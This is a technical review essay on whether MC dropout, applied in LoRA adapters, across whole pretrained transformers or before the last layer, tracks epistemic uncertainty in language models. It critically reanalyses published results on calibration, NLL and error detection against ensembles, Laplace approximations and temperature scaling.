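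A large dataset is less likely to constrain a model's predictions about rare subjects. In a linear model with a noise variance of 1, a weight informed by only ten examples has a variance of about 0.1, whether the rest of the dataset contains a thousand examples or a trillion. Good calibration doesn't rule out this kind of uncertainty either, since a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving even odds on every two-way question it hasn't learned to answer.

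Comparisons with full fine-tuning give mixed evidence on how much correctable error stays in a frozen base. Coscia and colleagues adapted a pretrained model to predict the band gap, an electronic property, of porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks. Their adapted model had an average error of 0.266 electronvolts, compared with 0.224 when they trained all the weights, so the same data supported better predictions than the adapter could reach with that base. On CIFAR-100, however, their adapted image model was slightly more accurate than a published result for full fine-tuning, at 93.62% against 93.25%, so freezing the base did not visibly reduce accuracy there. Both comparisons are of accuracy, which measures the omitted variance only indirectly.

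Doyle defends the narrow score on other grounds, arguing that dropout throughout the base may react to shifts irrelevant to the task, whereas the adapter's variance changes most sharply near the task's decision boundaries, where the most likely class switches. Ignoring irrelevant shifts would be useful, but sharp changes near a boundary are weak evidence of relevance, because any noise moves probabilities most there. The narrow score also cannot detect errors like the misfiled complaint, which affect the task but come from the frozen weights.

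A direct test would pretrain several bases, fine-tune each with the same adapter recipe and compare their predictions. With K bases and M passes for each, one can estimate the omitted term for an input as

variance of the K average predictions − (average variance between passes) / M.

The subtraction removes the sampling noise in the averages. If the result were small next to the variance between passes, and including it barely changed how the inputs rank by uncertainty, the defenders of adapter-only dropout would be right for that model and task. With five bases, a single variance estimate is typically off by about 70% even when outputs are normally distributed, so the test would need to pool many inputs. The bases should also be pretrained on different samples of the data, because changing only the random seed captures chance effects in training and may miss gaps that all the bases share.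 Since the test requires repeated pretraining, it is practical only for small models.

Comparing an adapter-only score with an ensemble of adapters takes much less compute, but it can't show whether the fixed weights hide uncertainty. In the band-gap experiment, the correlation between predicted variance and squared error was modest for both methods, at 0.346 for BaLoRA and 0.309 for an ensemble of LoRA models. All the ensemble's members share the same frozen base, so the ensemble, like BaLoRA, omits uncertainty about the base weights.

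Another possible test is to deliberately create a gap in what the frozen weights contain. Researchers could pretrain two small models on the same text, except that one corpus omits a chosen subject, and then fine-tune both in the same way on a task unrelated to that subject. If adapter-only dropout can reveal uncertainty in the base model, it should give higher uncertainty scores on questions about the subject for the model whose pretraining text omitted it. Similar scores for the two models would mean that the method had missed the gap.

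## Whether dropout can be switched on throughout a pretrained transformer

Adapter-only dropout omits uncertainty about the frozen weights. Masking units in the pretrained layers too could capture some of it without further training. But many large language models had no dropout during pretraining, and masks may disturb such a network in ways that have little to do with what it has learned.

### Why developers dropped dropout

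Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention with feed-forward blocks (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs), small networks that process each token's vector separately. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the fall in the usual dropout rate. Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout at a rate of 0.5, and the larger version of the original transformer used 0.3. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, all from 2018 to 2020, used 0.1, and the developers of LLaMA report no dropout. Liu, Benjamin and Zador computed their scores for Llama models with a dropout rate of 0.1 in attention, so those scores probably came from masks that were not used in pretraining.

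Large models usually pretrain for a single epoch, processing each text only once, which leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent. To test whether dropout also does harm, Liu, Bauer and Manning pretrained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also pretrained 160-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models on a large public collection of text. They compared no dropout with rates of up to 0.3, and with "early dropout", which they switched off after the first 35% of training.

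The models without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. The Pythia models without it also more often gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. After fine-tuning, the BERT model without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also did worse than no dropout. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 was less harmful than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

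Another of their experiments suggests why masks might do more damage in a model pretrained without dropout. When they tried to overwrite facts in the BERT models, one of two editing methods succeeded more often in the model without dropout. They hypothesize that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, all of which an edit has to change. If so, a network without dropout has fewer copies left when a mask removes a unit. This evidence is indirect, since they did not compare any model's answers with masks on and off, and the other editing method showed no difference.

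### Masks that training never included

A network trained without dropout can be fragile when units are dropped. Suppose two units both have the value 1, and the output is a weighted sum of them. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 10 and −9. Training without dropout may produce either pair, although weight decay favours the smaller weights. Training with dropout strongly favours the smaller weights, because dropping one unit with the larger weights gives an output near 10 or −9.

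| Weights | Output without dropout | Standard deviation at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 and −9 | 1 | 1.35 |

Both networks make the same prediction from the same data, but the spread is 19 times as large in one as in the other. The spread depends on how training arranged the weights, which the data did not determine.

The Bayesian justification also fails, because it relies on training with masks to fit the approximate posterior. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes keeping the trained weights and choosing the dropout rates afterwards, by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled data. It argues that, for normally distributed outputs, these rates bring the dropout distribution as close as possible to the posterior. But only the rates can change, so even the closest distribution may be a poor approximation. In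 the example above, no choice of rate turns 10 and −9 into 0.5 and 0.5.

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that the usable range of rates is also very narrow. In a network trained without dropout, the prediction error rises quickly with the rate. At rates low enough to avoid this, the variance between passes is far smaller than the errors. Their solution is to choose a low rate and multiply every variance by

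C = (1/N) Σ (errorₙ² / varianceₙ),

computed on N held-out examples. If the squared errors are typically 4 and the variances 0.01, C is 400. With this correction, dropout added after training was competitive with dropout used throughout training on eight small regression datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks. The correction repairs the scale and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, so it helps only if the low-rate masks already disturb the right predictions most.

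### One percent dropout in a language model

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, tried dropout on a language model without retraining it. They dropped 1% of the outputs of the upper MLP layers and measured accuracy on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They compared this with additive noise, which adds a small random number to each output.

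| Disturbance | Accuracy on CSQA |
|---|---|
| None | 70.11% |
| Additive noise | 70.83% |
| 1% dropout | 67.50% |

They do not name the model used in this test. Llama-2-7B-chat is the most likely candidate, because their supplementary experiments use it unless they specify another. But it could also be the 13-billion-parameter version, because the scores listed for the 7B model in another CSQA experiment are the same as those for the 13B model in the main results.

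Dropout lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, or about 32 of the 1,221 validation questions. The results are reported without a margin of error. If the dropout masks changed whether the answer was right on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the 2.6-point loss, but it could easily explain the 0.7-point gain from additive noise.

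Liu, Pourreza and colleagues suggest that additive noise is gentler than dropout because it does not remove any information entirely. The two also differ in size, since dropping a unit with the value 10 changes it by 10, whereas the additive noise in their experiments changes any unit by at most about 0.1. They did not match the sizes of the two disturbances, so the result does not show that dropout would still do harm at a rate low enough to cause an equally small disturbance.

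Additive noise did help detect wrong answers. Each question was asked ten times, with new noise each time and the usual random choice of tokens, and the entropy of the ten final answers was the uncertainty score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the noise raised the AUROC of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.716 to 0.761. Across six models and three datasets, the average AUROC rose in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.067. The gain doesn't seem to come only from more varied answers, because raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise brought no improvement, whereas adding noise at 0.8 did.

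Adding noise to every layer raised the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.707 in one test on CSQA, compared with 0.691 for noise in the upper layers alone. The noise had to be ten times smaller, because disturbances in early layers grow as they pass through the network. This is the most encouraging result for randomness throughout a pretrained model. It is evidence for a useful error detector more than for a Bayesian posterior, because Liu, Pourreza and colleagues chose the size of the noise by its performance on validation data, not from anything learned in pretraining. They report only accuracy for dropout, so their results don't show whether disagreement between dropout samples would have detected errors as well.

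### Nineteen smaller models under dropout

Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested 19 transformers with about 4 million to 355 million parameters in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*. They fine-tuned each model on 800 examples and tested it on 200 others, with 100 passes per example. In half the examples, the model had to judge whether a given answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was right, which they call a memory task. In the other half, it had to judge whether a given continuation of an everyday scene was the right one, which they call reasoning. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on both tasks. The table gives the average accuracy of the 19 models under the five dropout settings.

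| Rate in attention | Rate in feed-forward blocks | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

Caiado and Hahsler's data can't support their conclusion that dropout disrupts memory but barely affects reasoning, which they suggest may use more redundant circuits. The models were already guessing on the reasoning task with dropout off, so they had almost no accuracy to lose. DeBERTa-v3-small, which scored 0.669 on reasoning at a dropout rate of 0.1, would be a better test of the claim.

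With dropout on at a rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with it off, about what one would expect if dropout had no consistent effect. With 200 test items, an accuracy of 0.7 has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. The evidence of harm therefore comes from the few large losses. Accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.497 for a RoBERTa model that its developers had already trained for question answering, from 0.640 to 0.489 for ALBERT, and from 0.800 to 0.700 for DeBERTa-v3-base.

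The scoring method may exaggerate these losses. Caiado and Hahsler averaged the accuracies of 100 separate passes, whereas MC dropout averages the predictions before choosing an answer. If 60% of the passes answer a question correctly, their method gives it a score of 0.6, but a majority vote over the passes would almost certainly be right. Averaging the predictions can also turn a partial score into a wrong answer, so only a direct calculation would show how much accuracy the RoBERTa model lost as an MC dropout predictor.

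Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The five largest losses add up to 59.5 percentage points, but the average over all 19 models fell by only 1.4 points, which makes a net loss of 26.6. The other 14 models must therefore have gained more than 2 points each on average, which is surprising if the only change was to mask units at random. Separate fine-tuning for each dropout setting would explain the gains, and the RoBERTa collapse could then be a failed training run, but the paper describes a single round of training.

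ALBERT's accuracy varied between passes even with dropout off, which suggests that one dropout layer stayed on. GPT-Neo's accuracy did not vary at all at a dropout rate of 0.1. The dropout setting may have had no effect on that model, though Caiado and Hahsler take the result as a sign of stability. They also report the loss of memory accuracy at high rates as 8.7 points in their conclusion, but it is 25.9 points in their results.

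They also did not test whether the passes disagreed more on questions that a model got wrong. They measured stability by the standard deviation of accuracy between passes, which describes a whole test set rather than individual questions. For the RoBERTa model, this standard deviation was 0.031, close to the 0.035 expected if every answer in every pass were a coin toss. The answers must have changed between passes on a large share of the questions, so disagreement could do little to identify the wrong ones.

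### Better calibration in BERT

UAT-LITE is a method that applies dropout throughout a fine-tuned BERT-type classifier and reports better calibration. Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, use rates of 0.1 for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for the feed-forward blocks. They run ten passes and average the raw class scores. They also measure how much each token's embedding varies between passes and use this to adjust attention. If a is the usual attention score between two tokens, the method replaces it with

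a · exp(−λU),

where U is the average standard deviation of the entries in the token's embedding and λ is a constant. A larger U shrinks the scores. In the default version, U belongs to the token that gathers information, so the adjustment spreads that token's attention more evenly.

U is a doubtful proxy for epistemic uncertainty, though Hossain and colleagues describe it as one. Nothing random comes before the mask on the embeddings, so at a dropout rate of 0.1 the standard deviation of an entry z is exactly |z|/3. Apart from sampling error, U is therefore a third of the average absolute value of the embedding's entries. The same token in the same position gets the same U whether the sentence is familiar or unlike anything in the training data.

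The next table gives the calibration error on three tasks: judging whether a passage answers a question (SQuAD 2.0), how two sentences are logically related (MNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, dropout off | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| UAT-LITE | 0.165 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.096 |
| Plain MC dropout, ten passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.089 |
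| Dropout off, temperature scaling | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.037 |

UAT-LITE reduced the average error by 10%, not the "approximately 20%" given in the paper's summary, and increased it on SST-2. Plain MC dropout did better on all three tasks, with an average reduction of 17%. Hossain and colleagues argue that the attention adjustment produced their gains, because dropout at the same three rates without it gave an average error of 0.116, worse than no dropout. But plain MC dropout also lacks the adjustment and still beat UAT-LITE, which suggests that the choice of rates and passes matters at least as much as the adjustment. Temperature scaling did far better than either method and takes almost no computation, whereas UAT-LITE took 22.7 times as long as a single ordinary pass.

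These results show that a pretrained transformer can tolerate dropout in all its layers. On MNLI, plain MC dropout lowered accuracy only from 71.6% to 70.9%. The results are weaker evidence that dropout identifies the model's mistakes. Hossain and colleagues rejected increasing numbers of the least confident predictions and measured the error rate among the rest. On six datasets, four of them unlike the training data, plain MC dropout improved this measure on two and worsened it on four. UAT-LITE improved it on one, matched the ordinary model on another and worsened it on four. Hossain and colleagues took confidence from the averaged prediction, so they have not tested whether disagreement between passes would rank errors better.

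### Separating accuracy from the uncertainty score

These results differ partly because some of the models were trained with dropout and others were not. BERT's developers pretrained it with dropout at 0.1, and it kept nearly all its accuracy with masks in every layer. The Llama models were pretrained without dropout, and a rate of only 1% in some layers measurably hurt their performance. But training with dropout does not seem to be enough. DeBERTa-v3-base lost ten points in Caiado and Hahsler's experiment at a typical training rate, whereas *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 20 passes raised the accuracy of a DeBERTa-v3 classifier from 91.3% to 93.2%. Different fine-tuning data and the scoring of single passes could both contribute to the difference.

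A model pretrained without dropout can still be trained with masks during fine-tuning. Liu, Bauer and Manning used dropout when they fine-tuned all their BERT models, and the one pretrained without it still did best. They updated all the weights. With LoRA, one could also apply masks to the frozen layers during fine-tuning, but only the adapter could learn to compensate for them.

A large loss of accuracy under dropout is evidence against the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. An average over plausible settings of the weights should predict about as well as the trained network, so if the masked networks together predict much worse, they are poor samples from the posterior. Their disagreement can still help detect errors. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a mask changes 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a third of the changed wrong answers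 become right, accuracy falls from 70% to 62%. But if a user keeps the original answers and treats a change as a warning, the warning detects errors with an AUROC of 0.70. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the score works either, since masks that never change an answer leave accuracy the same but detect no errors.

The models that Liu, Bauer and Manning released would allow a direct test of whether pretraining without dropout damages the uncertainty score or only the accuracy of the masked passes. One could fine-tune a BERT pretrained with dropout and one pretrained without it on the same task, take each model's answers with dropout off, then apply the same dropout masks to both and compare how well disagreement among the masked passes ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

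## Whether dropout in adapters or the last layer tracks error in language models

Applying dropout throughout a pretrained model can lower its accuracy, so researchers who test MC dropout on large fine-tuned models often apply it only in the LoRA adapters. They have mainly tested whether averaging predictions over several passes improves calibration. In models with 7 billion parameters or more, averaging has improved calibration only slightly, while methods that need no extra passes have improved it a lot. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether the passes disagree more on wrong answers.

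### Ten passes through Llama-2

Later papers still reuse figures from the 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, though it is old for language model research. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with rank-8 adapters on the query matrices, the value matrices and the output layer. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 on the adapters and averaged ten passes for each prediction. Answers in the six tasks are one token long, either a multiple-choice letter or "true" or "false".

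They compared dropout with an average over three checkpoints of a single training run, an ensemble of three separately trained adapters, and their own method, a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights. The table shows their results after 5,000 training steps, averaged over the six tasks. The NLL uses natural logarithms, so giving each of two options a 50% probability scores 0.69.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
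|---|---|---|---|
| One run, dropout off | 76.1% | 0.198 | 1.76 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 76.1% | 0.188 | 1.58 |
| Three checkpoints of one run | 76.3% | 0.163 | 1.28 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.2% | 0.152 | 1.33 |
| Laplace, output-layer adapter only | 76.1% | 0.158 | 0.97 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 76.0% | 0.051 | 0.60 |

Dropout reduced the calibration error by 5% and the negative log-likelihood by 10%. Averaging three checkpoints reduced both further with fewer passes, and the Laplace approximation over all the adapters cut the calibration error by about three quarters.

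The model was severely overconfident. On WinoGrande-S, a small dataset in which the model chooses which of two words fills a blank, it got 67% of the questions right but had an NLL of 3.15, far worse than the 0.69 it would have had by giving even odds on every question. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For WinoGrande-S, this gives an average confidence of 98.6% with dropout off and 97.2% with ten dropout passes, when good calibration would have put it at about 68%.

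In a second set of experiments, Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data for tuning and used the checkpoint that was most accurate on it. Dropout lowered the average ECE from 0.180 to 0.173 and the NLL from 1.42 to 1.31. Temperature scaling lowered them to 0.064 and 0.60, and the Laplace approximation did only slightly better, at 0.048 and 0.57. Most of the calibration error in these models was therefore uniform overconfidence, which a user can correct without knowing anything about individual questions.

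### Questions from unfamiliar subjects

A constant correction may fail when the questions change, which is when an epistemic score should help. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other question sets. Two contained similar science questions. The rest came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and covered computer science, engineering, law and health. The table averages the four MMLU subjects, using the model from 5,000 training steps. Assigning equal probability to four options would give an NLL of 1.39.

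| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, dropout off | 42.2% | 0.355 | 2.08 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 41.9% | 0.350 | 2.04 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 42.6% | 0.315 | 1.92 |
| Three checkpoints of one run | 41.4% | 0.307 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 42.7% | 0.210 | 1.54 |

Every method had a worse NLL than assigning even odds would give. Dropout helped even less here than on the familiar questions, where it lowered the ECE from 0.161 to 0.150. On the two sets of similar science questions, it lowered the ECE by less than 0.01.

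Dropout barely changed how much the model's average confidence fell on unfamiliar subjects. With dropout off, confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, fell 17.1 percentage points, from about 95% on OpenBookQA to 78% on the MMLU subjects. With dropout on, it fell 17.6 points, from about 95% to 77%. Accuracy fell by more than 36 points. Nearly all of the drop in confidence therefore came from the ordinary output distribution, and the dropout masks added half a point.

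The choice of checkpoint mattered much more than dropout. The model selected on held-out data had an ECE of 0.236 on the same four subjects, a third lower than that of the model from 5,000 steps. Adding dropout to the selected model lowered its ECE to 0.234.

### Why RoBERTa gained more

Dropout worked much better on RoBERTa, an older and smaller type of model that classifies text. Yang and colleagues again used rank-8 adapters and a dropout rate of 0.1. They also repeated the Llama experiment with Mistral-7B. The RoBERTa rows below leave out one of the six tasks, on which the smaller RoBERTa model had an accuracy of only 22.5% on a two-way choice.

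| Model | ECE, dropout off | ECE, dropout on | NLL, dropout off | NLL, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| RoBERTa-large (355 million) | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.198 | 0.188 | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.125 | 0.117 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

On RoBERTa-base, MC dropout was better calibrated on average than the Laplace approximation, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073. MC dropout also raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.0%. These results suggest that it can work well on a model with adapters.

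Comparing RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large doesn't establish that dropout becomes less useful as a model grows. Yang and colleagues conclude that the larger model benefits less, and its calibration error did fall less, by 45% compared with 53% in the smaller model. But its NLL fell more, by 32% compared with 24%. The same pattern holds for the checkpoints chosen on held-out data.

The sharp drop comes between RoBERTa and the two 7-billion-parameter models, and size is only one possible reason. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the position of the dropout masks. The standard setup for fine-tuning RoBERTa adds a hidden layer before the output, with dropout in front of it, whereas the Llama model has dropout only on its adapters. A mask just before the output layers disturbs everything they receive, while a mask on an adapter disturbs only a small correction to a frozen layer. RoBERTa's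 frozen layers also normally contain dropout. If that dropout was active during the ten passes, most of the network was stochastic.

The tasks also differed, so the position of the masks is only a possible explanation. One could test it with little compute by running the same fine-tuned RoBERTa model with masks only in the adapters, only before the output layers, and in both places. If the gain disappears with masks only in the adapters, the RoBERTa results don't support adapter-only dropout.

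### A model with 14 billion parameters

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested dropout in *Bayesian-LoRA* on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest model with a dropout result among these comparisons. They fine-tuned it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and scored both the final answers and the probabilities of the written-out reasoning.

Their own method makes both adapter matrices random. For each matrix, it learns a distribution over a 9 by 9 grid of numbers, expands a sample from that distribution to the full size of the matrix, and adds a little noise. Training maximises an evidence lower bound, as in Gal and Ghahramani's theory, but adjusts the distribution along with the weights. At inference they average four samples.

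| Method on MATH | Answer accuracy | ECE of the reasoning | NLL of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 0.122 | 2.17 |
| MC dropout | 50.0% | 0.119 | 2.10 |
| Temperature scaling | 49.9% | 0.107 | 1.96 |
| Laplace approximation | 49.8% | 0.071 | 0.81 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1% | 0.058 | 0.51 |

Dropout again changed little, lowering both the calibration error and the NLL by about 3%. Lin and colleagues do not report a margin of error for this table, or the rate and number of passes for the dropout baseline. Their ordinary LoRA model used rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices with a dropout rate of 0.05. If the baseline used that rate too, its masks produced less than half the variance of a rate of 0.1, because the variance is proportional to p/(1 − p). The low rate would then partly explain the small effect. They did not test dropout on their largest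 model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

The paper seems to repeat the Llama-2 experiment, but its dropout results there are not new evidence, because all 18 dropout averages on the six multiple-choice tasks match figures that Yang and colleagues had already published. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of Lin and colleagues' structured distribution from the benefit of adding noise, although they argue that it does. They trained their own model with a different learning rate and with label smoothing, which teaches a model to put slightly less than full probability on the right answer and so reduces overconfidence without any randomness in the weights.

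Their comparison under distribution shift has a related problem, because it evaluates dropout and the Laplace approximation at different checkpoints. Averaged over the four MMLU subjects, ECE is 0.350 for dropout at the overtrained 5,000-step checkpoint and 0.172 for the Laplace approximation at the checkpoint chosen on held-out data. Dropout's ECE is 0.234 at the second checkpoint, so most of the gap is due to the checkpoints.

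Lin and colleagues also measured how well a fine-tuned model predicts each token of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with four dropout passes. Dropout lowered the NLL from 1.75 to 1.70 over the whole test set, but raised it slightly, from 5.16 to 5.19, on the 5% of tokens where the ordinary model was least certain. Calibration error did the opposite, rising over the whole test set and falling on those uncertain tokens. Dropout therefore gave no clear benefit on the tokens where better uncertainty estimates would have been most useful.

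### Better averages without better warnings

ECE and NLL depend only on the averaged prediction, and neither Yang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report whether disagreement between dropout passes ranks wrong answers above right ones. Better calibration does not imply that a model will skip more of the questions it would get wrong, though Lin and colleagues argue that it does. On WinoGrande-S, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.308 to 0.128, but with only two options, dividing the raw scores by a constant leaves the questions in the same order of confidence. A user who skips the least certain fifth would skip the same questions before and after scaling, and would see the same errors on the rest.

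The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often the passes disagreed on errors. Almost all of the NLL on WinoGrande-S comes from the third of the questions that the model got wrong, so dividing the NLL by the error rate gives the average loss on those questions, about 9.7 with dropout off and 8.7 with it on. These losses correspond to a geometric average probability for the right option of about 1 in 16,000 with dropout off and about 1 in 6,000 after averaging ten passes. If even one of the ten passes had favoured the right option on a question, that option's averaged probability would have been at least 1 in 20. So on many of the errors, all ten passes must have favoured the same wrong answer.

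The improvement in NLL is no evidence that the passes differ in ways that help to rank the answers, though they could still do so in small ways, for example by giving the wrong option 99% in one pass and 99.9% in another. If the masks only added random noise to the difference between the two raw scores, with the same standard deviation of just under 1.4 on every question, averaging over many passes would multiply a tiny probability by about 2.5, which is the whole improvement seen here. Such noise would contain no information about which questions the model had failed to learn.

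Researchers could check for this with their existing outputs. They could set a temperature that gives the single run the same average confidence as the dropout average, then compare the two on NLL. Any remaining advantage for dropout would mean that the masks lower confidence more on the predictions that warrant it. They could also group questions into narrow bands of single-run confidence and measure how often, within each band, a wrong answer has a higher mutual information score than a right one. A rate of one half in every band would mean that the dropout passes don't help identify errors once the confidence from one run is known.

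### Ensembles that share a base

An ensemble of adapters avoids one weakness of dropout because its members are trained separately and can reach different solutions. In the Llama-2 experiments, three members disagreed with each other more than ten dropout passes did. The ensemble's averaged confidence on WinoGrande-S was about 93%, compared with 97% for dropout, and its accuracy across the six tasks was about one percentage point higher.

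The members still agreed on many errors. By the same calculation as before, the ensemble assigned the right option a probability of about 1 in 2,200 on the questions it got wrong. If one of the three members had favoured the right option, the average probability would have been at least 1 in 6. The members share both their fine-tuning data and their frozen base, so we can't tell from this figure alone which caused the shared mistakes.

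Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral and Llama base models for the same tasks and report the results at the same number of steps. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of their two science exam sets, the adapted Mistral model got 82.3% right and the adapted Llama model 66.3%, so Mistral must have correctly answered at least 16 questions in every 100 that Llama did not. The information needed to answer those questions was evidently available to a model with 7 billion parameters and the same fine-tuning examples, so the difference lay in the base model or in how well the training settings suited it.

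The Llama model's average confidence on this dataset was about 97%, and ten dropout passes lowered it only to about 95%. The three-adapter ensemble reached 68.2% accuracy, closer to a single Llama model than to Mistral, so retraining the adapter recovered little of the accuracy that a different base model could provide. Because Mistral is a stronger model than Llama rather than an equally plausible alternative, the 16-point gap between them doesn't measure the variance between plausible base models. It does show that many of the adapted model's confident errors were not inevitable given the questions and the fine-tuning data.

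An ensemble of adapters on both Llama and Mistral would show whether disagreement across base models helps detect these errors. This test can use existing models, so it doesn't require repeated pretraining. The simplest version would compare three pairs: two Llama adapters, two Mistral adapters, and one of each. It would measure how often the members of each pair disagree on questions that the more confident member gets wrong.

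### Learned masks and the last layer

Some newer methods keep the idea of random masks but let training decide how random they should be. One of these, by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, places an on/off switch on each of the r components of an adapter. The adapter then computes

B D A x,

where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. Training learns a separate probability for each switch, and each prediction averages ten random settings of the switches. A rank-8 adapter has only 256 such settings. Zhang and colleagues report that the learned switches outperform dropout at a fixed rate on the same components.

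Learning the probabilities partly addresses Osband's objection that the spread reflects the dropout rate, because more data can make the adapter less random, as in *Concrete Dropout*. If the prior probability is one half, moving a switch's probability to 99% adds a penalty of 0.64 to the training objective. An average gain in fit of 0.00064 per example offsets that penalty with 1,000 examples, and 0.000064 per example does so with 10,000.

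What the switches measure is narrower than uncertainty about the answer. The variance formula for a mask after A still applies, except that each component i has its own probability qᵢ of being on:

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) aᵢ² ‖bᵢ‖².

Components that the model learned during training to keep or remove contribute almost no variance. Nearly all of it comes from components whose usefulness the fine-tuning data didn't make clear. Doyle's zero-variance result also still holds, whatever the probabilities are.

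In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated passes require too much computation for large pretrained models. Instead of using random weights, they train a small extra network that takes as input the model's last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its raw scores. For each input, the small network gives a distribution over ways to rescale those scores. The rescaled scores become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities.

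A Dirichlet distribution can distinguish the coin from the Swahili word without disagreement between passes. For two classes, the parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give even odds. With (50, 50), it is nearly certain that the odds are even, and the mutual information is about 0.007 bits. With (1, 1), every possible probability is equally likely, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Chun and colleagues prove that ordinary training does not determine the sum of the parameters, since a model can reach almost zero loss with either a moderate sum or an enormous one, so they train a separate network to set the scale for each input.

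They judge the method by ranking as well as accuracy, measuring how well it identifies correct answers and separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They report, for both image classifiers and language models, better results than the existing post-hoc methods they tried, with almost no added computation.

Like this method, dropout before the last layer works from the last hidden state alone, so two inputs with the same hidden state must get the same uncertainty. Suppose a pretrained model has never learned about a rare drug and represents its name almost exactly like that of a common one. Any score based on the last hidden state will then make a question about the rare drug look familiar. Dropout in adapters at earlier layers could in principle give the two names different uncertainty, but it won't necessarily be higher for the rare drug.

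### Varying the random share in one model

The experiment that comes closest to testing subset size uses Laplace noise instead of dropout. Yang and colleagues kept the fine-tuned Llama-2 model fixed and made the adapters random in the top 8, 16 or 24 of its 32 layers, or in all 32. The table averages the results over the six tasks.

| Random adapters | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.158 | 0.97 |
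| Top 8 layers | 0.053 | 0.62 |
| Top 16 layers | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Top 24 layers | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| All adapters | 0.051 | 0.60 |

Randomness in a quarter of the layers worked almost as well as randomness in all of them, which fits Sharma and colleagues' argument that a few random weights can be enough. Randomness in only the output layer did much worse. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in the raw scores came from the layers below the output layer.

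However, once they tuned the amount of noise on held-out data, the output layer alone was nearly as well calibrated as all the adapters, with an ECE of 0.054 against 0.048. On the four MMLU subjects it was better calibrated, at 0.14 against 0.17. They explain that tuning can increase the noise in the last layer until the raw scores vary enough, which gives a distribution very different from the one Bayesian inference would produce. Because a small subset of weights with inflated noise can match a large one on calibration, calibration can't show which subset better represents the model's uncertainty.

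Lin and colleagues varied the position of their random adapters in Qwen3-14B, from two attention matrices per layer to every linear layer. On a set of easy science questions, accuracy stayed between 94.49% and 94.59% and the NLL between 0.1347 and 0.1348. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it is more likely that the frozen base model already answered nearly all of these questions correctly and the adapters barely mattered. Adapters that changed the model's predictions substantially would be unlikely to agree so closely from such different positions. The base model's score on this task would show whether this is right, but they don't give it. They also retrained the model for each position, so the experiment changed the weights as well as the position of the adapters.

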